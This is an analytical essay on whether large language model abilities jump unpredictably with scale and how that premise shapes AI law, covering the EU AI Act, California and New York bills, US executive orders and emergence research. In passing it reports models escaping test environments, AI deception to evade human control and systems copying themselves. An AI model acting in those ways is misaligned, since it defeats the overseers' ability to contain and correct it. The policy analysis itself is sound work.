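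Two further problems make it more dangerous to discover an ability late. Safeguards on released models often fail against determined users, and a developer can't design a safeguard against an ability it doesn't know about. Models can also spread beyond the developer's control. Meta shared its language model LLaMA only with approved researchers, but within a week of the announcement, users had posted the model's parameters on several websites. Once copies are circulating, a company that discovers a dangerous ability can no longer withdraw the model. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues thought developers might have to hold back open release of frontier models until they could demonstrate that it was safe.

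The proposed safety standards match these worries quite closely. Developers would assess each model for dangerous abilities during and right after training, let outside experts test it, and base release decisions on the results. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer would restrict the model and monitor it for perhaps 12 months. Developers would also run a lighter assessment of every released model about every three months to account for new prompting methods and tools.

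### A reply to the sceptics, a threshold and a limit on jumps

The sceptical study in that footnote, released in April 2023, argued that researchers create the jumps through their choice of scoring rule. Anderljung and colleagues reply in an appendix that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people care about, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. They add that even if some smoother score could predict the crash rate, nobody knows in advance which one. For example, an answer to a mathematics problem might count as "less wrong" because the number is closer to the true one, or because only one operation was mistaken, and the two measures could give different forecasts.

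The reply about smoother scores is a partial concession. On this view, an ability may be improving smoothly by some measure, but forecasters can't yet pick the measure. That is enough to support the policy, but the case for it then depends on the state of forecasting, which can improve. The white paper accepts this and calls for more research on predicting abilities. Although the rules are justified by unpredictability, they would include a duty to predict what a planned model will be able to do. The white paper suggests that developers use small versions of the model to make the prediction, and avoid training the full one if the predicted abilities are worrying.

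A law must also identify the models it covers, preferably before they exist. The white paper makes no firm recommendation but describes "one simple approach", covering any general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 320 times what GPT-3 used, and the paper estimates that the compute alone would cost around $100 million or more. Compute is an objective measure, companies plan it in advance, and it correlates with the breadth of a model's abilities and with a developer's capacity to pay for compliance. The main drawback is that better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold over time by a formula.

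Regulators who set a compute threshold use a model's overall performance, which is predictable, as a stand-in for specific capabilities that are not. If they could tell which training runs would produce a model that can design weapons, they would regulate only those runs. A compute threshold in a law therefore usually rests on the unstated premise that such capabilities are unpredictable. This inference isn't certain, because a legislature may also choose a high threshold simply to spare small companies.

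The white paper addresses sudden capability gains most directly by advising companies to avoid large jumps between the successive models they train and release. A standard could define a large jump as a multiple of the compute used to train the biggest model "known to be safe", adjusted for better algorithms. The paper doesn't propose a specific multiple.

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show what a rule limiting each model to twice the compute of the one before could do. Between the two largest versions, compute rose almost fourteenfold and the score rose from 8.4% to 80.4%. Under the rule, OpenAI would have had to train at least three models in between. If the score was rising steeply but smoothly, those models would have shown the rise in progress. If there was a true break, the first model beyond it would still have surprised testers, although its other abilities would have improved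 only slightly. The rule therefore gives the most warning when the improvement is not sharp in the strict sense.

### The Senate hearing and the Bletchley Declaration

On 25 July 2023, a US Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI. Two of them, Amodei and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued for acting before harm appeared, but neither based the argument on sudden jumps in capability as models scale.

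In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told senators that "the progress is predictable". He multiplied three trends: the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling about every year. The product was roughly a six- to twentyfold increase each year. He argued that lawmakers should therefore make policy for the technology that would exist two or three years later.

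His main example was biological weapons. Anthropic and outside specialists had spent six months testing whether AI models could supply the hard steps in making one that can't be looked up in a textbook. The models supplied some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He concluded from a "straightforward extrapolation" that, unless companies added safeguards, there was a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years.

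*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which Amodei co-wrote, had treated specific abilities as something trends don't reveal. Here, he used a trend to forecast a specific, dangerous ability. The two positions are compatible if partial success is a good early sign of an ability and most surprises come in abilities that nobody has been tracking. But anyone who fully accepts step 2 of the Unexpected Capabilities Problem should be suspicious of such forecasts, whatever they predict.

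Amodei said it was hard to learn what bad behaviour a model is capable of without releasing it widely. He asked for tests at regular points during training and before release, with the power to keep a failing model off the market, and he accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. This position, which is stronger than the one usually attributed to his company in 2023, assumes that progress is smooth and tests are imperfect.

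In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell doubted that more data and computing power alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect. He noted that language models still made mistakes in multi-digit addition after seeing millions of examples, which seems at odds with the claim that addition had emerged in 2020. Later models overcame this difficulty. Russell thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing and that their timing was unpredictable. For comparison, in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next morning Leo Szilard read about it in the newspaper and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

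Russell used this to argue for preparing early. He argued that providers should have to show that a system meets safety criteria before they sell it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do, and that regulators should remove systems that violate basic rules, for instance by copying themselves or breaking into other computers. His premise is that an invention can come at any moment, which makes the warning time short. No scaling curve, smooth or jagged, would be evidence for or against that premise.

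Governments adopted a version of the claim that November, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which attributes the risks of misuse and loss of control partly to the fact that the abilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This emphasis on not understanding the models is closer to Russell's worry than to Wei and colleagues' charts. The signatories promised to cooperate on research, testing and "risk-based policies", but made no binding commitments.

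Campaigners continued to use the sharper version of the claim. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, told policymakers in its *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024) to assume that more advanced systems will have dangerous abilities that are mostly absent in the best current ones. The overview's first illustration is water, which stays in its container as it warms and escapes as steam once it boils. That change is abrupt but predictable. Another example is the chess program AlphaZero, which began to give weight to the safety of its king after 32,000 training steps. That change happened during the training of a single model, so it is no evidence about what a larger model will do.

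### What the laws cover

Legislators wrote little of this reasoning into their texts, so readers have to infer the premise from how each law defines the models it covers and what it requires. The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Models covered | Position in December 2026 | Use of unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (2023) | Models with dangerous abilities; provisionally, any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked January 2025 | Assumes it through the threshold |
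| EU AI Act (2024) | Models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Cites late discovery in a recital; assumes the rest through the threshold |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Models that the Act classes as a systemic risk | Voluntary means of complying with the Act | Does not need it; requires forecasts |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training compute | Vetoed September 2024 | Assumes it through the threshold |
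| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | In force | Does not need it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | As in SB 53, after amendment | Takes effect January 2027 | Does not need it |
| US executive order 14409 (2026) | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | In force; companies take part voluntarily | Does not need it |

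### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed executive order 14110 two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" by its capabilities, as a general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. The listed examples involve weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

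The phrase "could be easily modified" extends the definition to capabilities discovered late. A model that performs poorly in tests still meets the definition if a little further training would make it dangerous. Safeguards don't exempt a model either, since users may get around them.

However, a company can't apply this definition before training unless it can forecast what the model will do. So the order set a provisional rule based on compute, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set a better one. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

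Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the order's figure of 10²⁶ less than four months earlier. The order doesn't explain the figure, so the match doesn't prove that Biden's officials took it from the white paper, though several of the paper's contributors were active in policy circles. The order required companies to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their red teaming. They did not need permission to train or release anything.

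Another clause of the order directed the Secretary of Energy to build tools for testing "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", especially those relevant to nuclear, chemical and biological threats. Such tests assume that capabilities can be extrapolated, so the order treated dangerous abilities as too hard to predict for a legal definition but predictable enough to plan tests around. I think these positions are compatible in practice, because a test programme can work from a rough guess, while a company needs a threshold it can check itself against.

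President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

### The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of those that pose a "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classed as posing a systemic risk if technical tools and methods show that it has high-impact capabilities.

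The Act defines that term as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, without naming any specific ability. Legislators therefore don't have to guess which dangerous ability will come next, since it will probably appear first in one of the most advanced models. The definition would work equally well if abilities grew smoothly.

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, in the 2024 wording reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a tenth of the American threshold and about 32 times GPT-3's training compute. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must change the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms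 have improved. Anderljung and colleagues had hoped for a formula, but the EU left these decisions to officials' discretion.

The Act's numbered recitals explain its provisions, and two of them bear on the premises. *Recital 111*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better "after its placing on the market" or once others begin to use it. It gives this possibility of late discovery as part of the reasoning for the classification. The recital doesn't mention abilities that jump with scale. It treats training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, which presupposes a fairly steady relation between the two.

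Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, as published by DATUREX, requires a provider to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it. According to the recital, providers know early because training takes considerable planning and they allocate the computing power beforehand. The AI Office may therefore learn that a powerful model is coming long before anyone, including the provider, can list what the model will do.

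The EU has since amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now in force as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The package mostly concerns other parts of the law. It postpones many of the duties for high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028, adds new prohibitions and gives the AI Office more enforcement power (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The core duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, are unchanged. Providers of those models face penalties from 2 August 2026, according to Your AI Reference, a site that follows the law.

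In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how a provider should meet the duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter treats unpredictability in almost the opposite way from the white paper.

Signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers, mostly according to what a model can do. They must then estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached so far. The estimates may be "time ranges or probability distributions" and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Signatories must give their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. When they assess a risk, they must also look at general trends in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency.

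The code is the only text in the table that requires developers to estimate when future dangers will arise. A company that thought dangerous abilities were strictly unpredictable could comply only by submitting a range too wide to be useful. The requirement rests on a weaker assumption, that developers can forecast abilities but will often be wrong and may discover some late. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must therefore leave a safety margin for improvements made after the assessment and for abilities that tests failed to bring out.

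### California's two bills and New York's

SB 1047 was a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire outside auditors, and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as weapons of mass destruction or attacks on infrastructure.

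The bill's opening findings warn that future AI may create "novel threats to public safety and security", but they don't claim that it will do so suddenly. That premise is implicit in the bill's structure, since it would have imposed costly duties on every model above a certain size, whether or not anyone had seen a dangerous ability in it.

Wiener's first version, from February 2024, relied more openly on the premise that abilities are unpredictable. It required a developer to determine, before training began, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after later modifications. A developer that could do so was exempt from most of the duties. One way to qualify was to show that the new model would perform worse than one already judged safe, much like the white paper's idea of measuring from the best model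 known to be harmless. But if abilities are unpredictable, frontier developers cannot honestly exclude hazardous ones, so the exemption is useless to the companies the bill targeted. Later amendments removed the exemption and required reasonable care instead.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Companies had lobbied for a veto, but Newsom accepted the precautionary principle behind the bill in his veto message, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before the state acts to protect the public. He objected to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

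Newsom then wrote that Californians need not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He didn't define the phrase, but he wanted evidence of where abilities were heading before the state imposed such heavy duties. That demand is reasonable if abilities follow measurable trends, but if they arrive without warning, nobody could complete the analysis in time, and a governor who required it would never sign a bill. He didn't address that possibility in his message, although it was the main reason people had given for acting early. He asked a group of experts to help the state work out what evidence it needed, and California's next bill drew on their report.

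Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, also by Wiener, a year to the day after the veto. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risk, including the capability levels at which they would consider a model dangerous. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of such models, and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and requires the Department of Technology to review its definitions each year from 2027.

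SB 53 does not depend on AI abilities being unpredictable. Its threshold determines who has to publish, and publication is useful whether abilities improve gradually or suddenly. The law even defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Read strictly, a developer's duty to assess catastrophic risks does not cover an ability that nobody could have foreseen. The duty to report incidents covers part of that gap, but only after an incident has happened.

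The findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The 10²⁶ figure is also already a weaker guide to a model's capability than it was in 2023. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, the rate Amodei gave the Senate, developers in 2026 could do with an eighth of the compute what took 10²⁶ operations in 2023.

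New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also covered cheaper models that a company had trained on a frontier model's output. This coverage was based on ability, which a developer can pass from a large model to a small one, rather than on the new model's compute.

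Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended law contains no ban on release. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them. Neither version cites unpredictability, but the original implicitly relied more on the idea because, like SB 1047, it used a compute threshold to restrict what companies could release.

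### Washington in 2026

For a year and a half after Trump revoked Biden's order, his administration mostly worked to remove rules on AI. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) traces the administration's change in approach to the demonstrated abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking skills, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Officials worried about how quickly such models could find weaknesses in computer networks.

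Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. They may also decline, because the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for defining the covered models, and the government introduced its voluntary review in early August.

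The order is the clearest example of a policy that doesn't depend on the claim that AI capabilities jump unpredictably. Mythos could already hack, and the government wanted to find out which other models could. A test of this kind catches a small model with a dangerous skill, which a compute threshold would miss. But it detects only one type of ability in a model that already exists, so it would miss an unexpected skill in biology. A threshold at least brings every very large model to the regulator's attention.

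By then Congress had produced many proposals but no law. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call also reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In return for the override, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo an audit twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Audits on a fixed schedule suit gradual change, but if a single release can bring a dangerous ability, a company would have plenty of time to train and release the model in the six months between audits.

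By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on one that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A House bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This would work for any ability discovered late, foreseen or not, as long as the developer still controls all the copies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. None of the House proposals was close to passing before the November elections, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows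 as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency regulation would mean losing the race to China.

The White House chose an agreement instead. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. Huang, who had told the industry two weeks earlier that it needed no new laws, was among them. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it asks companies that train and release frontier models for four layers of control:

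- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from breaking into outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees to it that the company fixes the problems.

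The accord responded to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had got out of their test environments, and none of its four layers depends on whether abilities arrive suddenly. Monitoring during training would help with late discovery if the company acts on what it sees. The accord sets no level of ability at which a company must stop, and creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves room for the measures to become law later, and two months after signing, Amodei published his own principles for such a law.

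As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that requires testing of frontier models or lets the government block a release. The binding rules come from the EU and California, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Both the Obernolte-Trahan draft and the Senate negotiators' draft would override state rules, so a federal law could either replace state requirements or add to them.

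## Do the jumps come from the way ability is measured?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many of the reported jumps come from the scoring rule. They argued that models can improve steadily as they grow and still seem to leap, because the test gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Anderljung and colleagues answered the study in a footnote and an appendix, but most of the later argument about whether the jumps are sharp starts from it.

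### How steady improvement can look like a jump

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and a mistake on one token doesn't affect the others. Exact matching requires all L tokens to be right, so the score is roughly

accuracy ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to scale through the loss. They assume that the loss per token falls as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so p = exp(−(N/c)^α), and

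accuracy ≈ exp(−L · (N/c)^α)

Everything in this formula changes smoothly. The table shows what exact matching does to a smooth rise in p.

| Chance of getting each token right | Five-token answers right | Twenty-token answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

On the twenty-token task, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per token would probably still get no answers right on an ordinary test. A smaller improvement, from 90% to 99%, raises the score from 12% to 82%. *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a newsletter from the education company deeplearning.ai, calls this a "combination lock" metric. Someone who knows nine digits of a ten-digit combination fails to open the lock, just as someone who knows none does.

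Under the formula, the loss has to fall by a factor of about 58 for accuracy to climb from 5% to 95%, however long the answer is. Charts of emergence usually show model size on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale a longer answer moves the climb towards larger models without making it any steeper. Exact matching therefore has its main effect at the start of the curve, where it hides improvement that has already begun.

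Smaller tests are more likely to miss a weak ability. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, it has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of getting none of 100 questions right, and researchers might well conclude that it lacks the ability. With 2,000 questions, the number OpenAI used for its three-digit sums, the chance of a zero score falls to about 14%.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their derivation is rough. Errors aren't independent, since a mistake in carrying can make more than one digit wrong, and their appendix includes "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". The argument therefore depends on whether real models behave like the formula.

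### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and pictures

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact matching, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models got larger. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer, and found steady improvement instead. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact matching, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly in line with p^L.

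Four model sizes are not many, though, and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Ruan and colleagues' warning about sparse data also applies to apparent smoothness, because a curve through four points can look smooth even if performance jumps between them.

OpenAI's results for three-digit addition allow a rough check across eight model sizes. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the chance of getting one digit right is the cube root of the score. That chance rises from 11% in the smallest model to 21% in the sixth, as compute increases about fiftyfold. It then reaches 44% in the next model, with barely twice the compute, and 93% in the largest. Correcting for exact matching this way makes the jump much gentler, but the curve still bends near 13 billion parameters. Some of the sums have four digits, which changes the percentages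 but doesn't remove the bend.

The second test used BIG-Bench, Wei and colleagues' main source. Schaeffer and colleagues searched it with an "emergence score", which divides a curve's total rise by the size of its typical step, so a flat line with one leap scores high. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five produced any candidate jumps. In the list Wei had compiled by hand, jumps appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under just two. Those two were exact matching and multiple-choice grading, which gives a model one point if it ranks the right option first and nothing otherwise.

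The strength of the 92% figure as evidence depends on how much of BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and the jumps rarely appeared under the other scores, which is some evidence that they come from the choice of metric. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a few jumps would appear by chance among so many combinations of task, metric and model family. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations, though they put the number at about a million.

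"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also re-scored Google's LaMDA models on BIG-Bench, which was possible because their outputs were public. On some tasks, LaMDA seemed to leap under multiple-choice grading. Those leaps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth.

For the third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", the researchers tried to produce jumps in computer vision, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they defined an ability as reconstructing an image with an error below a chosen cut-off, that ability appeared suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same effect when they received credit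 only for classifying every character in a set correctly.

This shows that a metric can produce a jump in a system that is improving smoothly, but not that a metric produced every jump on Wei's list. In the paper's limitations, Schaeffer and colleagues deny claiming that "large language models cannot display emergent abilities". They also note that they couldn't test several of the models with reported jumps, including PaLM, because those models were private.

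### When nearly right is no use

Many all-or-nothing scores are the ones that matter in practice. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that a model that can almost do a task isn't much more useful than one that can't do it at all. Anderljung and colleagues make the same reply, using self-driving cars as an example. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on what people want.

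The formula p^L can even support the case for worry. Here L is the number of steps in a task, such as breaking into a computer network, and p is the chance of completing each step. If the task has 20 steps, an improvement from 90% to 99% per step raises the attacker's success rate from 12% to 82%. That increase is dangerous even if the underlying improvement was smooth. In real tasks, a failed step matters less than the formula assumes, because an agent that notices the failure can often try again. Partial success can also be dangerous by itself. For example, a model that can do only half the hard steps in making a biological weapon still helps a person who can do the rest.

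CSET's second objection is that researchers devised the smooth metrics after seeing the jumps, so the existence of these metrics doesn't show that anyone could have used them to forecast the jumps. Anyone can straighten a rising curve afterwards by rescaling its axis. Token edit distance is a more natural choice than that, but only because the answers to arithmetic problems divide neatly into digits. CSET's counterexample is a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with the help of a language model and some without. It isn't obvious which smooth score RAND could have used to predict the scale at which a model starts to improve such plans.

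In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives several reasons for caring about emergence, and not all of them depend on abilities appearing sharply. One is that scaling curves from smaller models don't easily predict these abilities. Others are that nobody specifies the abilities when training a model to predict the next word, and that nobody has tested every possible task. The argument about metrics bears on the first reason. The other two are more about abilities being discovered late, and would hold even if every published curve were smooth.

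*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, disputes that the jumps "evaporate" in Schaeffer and colleagues' charts. It also considers the cut-off of 100 on the emergence score stringent, which would mean that milder jumps go uncounted.

Wei and colleagues had raised a more basic difficulty in 2022. They wrote that exact matching may explain why final answers improve suddenly, but not why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance. The formula p^L explains how a smooth rise in p can produce an apparent jump, but it doesn't explain a jump in p itself. Later experiments looked for jumps in p.

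### Abilities that wait for a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. The researchers, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a saved copy of each after about every 43 billion tokens. They trained the other 28, which had 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens. They evaluated all the models on 12 tests.

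Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of training text. On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 smaller models never did much better than guessing.

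Du and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule caused the jumps. For the two exam collections, they replaced right-or-wrong grading with a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and the same threshold appeared.

The Brier score, however, was already improving before the threshold, and this is the metric that had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns only to spread its confidence evenly, with 25% on each option, the score falls to 0.75, even though the model is no better at identifying the answer. A smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore come from a model becoming less overconfident, and Du and colleagues conclude that their models were doing no better than guessing until they reached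 the threshold. They did not re-examine LaMDA, so their finding weakens the earlier result but does not overturn it.

Du and colleagues found a sharp start followed by a gradual climb. A developer who tests often enough would see the ability improve over many saved copies of the model and have time to react. The paper also uses continuous measures only for the exam questions. For the word problems it reports exact matching, and the p^L argument could still explain those results.

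If abilities wait for a certain loss, that would explain some of the cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one. Du and colleagues give the example of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, after training on more and better-filtered text. It also makes the start of an ability partly predictable. Call the threshold η and put it into the scaling law L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α). The compute at which the ability starts is then

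C = (A / (η − L∞))^(1/α)

When the exponent α is small, a slightly lower loss threshold can take several times as much compute to reach, so someone who knows roughly where the threshold lies may have almost no idea which model will cross it. The figure of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other laboratories' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that there may be no thresholds beyond the ones they saw.

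A model can be changing even when its average score is flat. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance got worse with scale before it got better. On easy ones, it rose, fell, and then improved steadily. The two patterns at first offset each other, so the average stayed flat until both were rising. Part of the apparent jump in these results comes from averaging, which testers could show by reporting scores for easy and hard questions separately.

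### Luck at a fixed size

Charts of emergence usually plot one model at each size. Training starts from random parameters and takes the text in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when researchers repeat the training with many seeds.

Zhao and colleagues began with very small models that learned addition with the digits in reverse order and with hints about their position. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes the results formed two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure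 to success. The same experiment could therefore produce a smooth curve or a sharp one, depending on which seed the researchers followed.

Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A company that trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden jump in ability. It also has a 9% chance of seeing a success followed by a failure. The company could not tell from two models that the odds had changed gradually.

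Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any one token of the answer, so exact matching hadn't created them. They also found a real threshold in the addition task. No model succeeded with fewer than three layers when they varied the number of layers, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer when they varied the number of heads. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use.) This fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that a task with several sequential steps may need a minimum number of layers. But the threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one model per size would probably have put it in the wrong place.

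Because training a large model 200 times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took two finished models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset their final layers to random values 80 times. They then trained each copy further on news articles mixed with exam questions from MMLU. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The larger model needed fewer exam questions, and at 10% all its copies scored around 25% or better. The copies also split into groups by their loss on the exam questions, but not by their general training loss.

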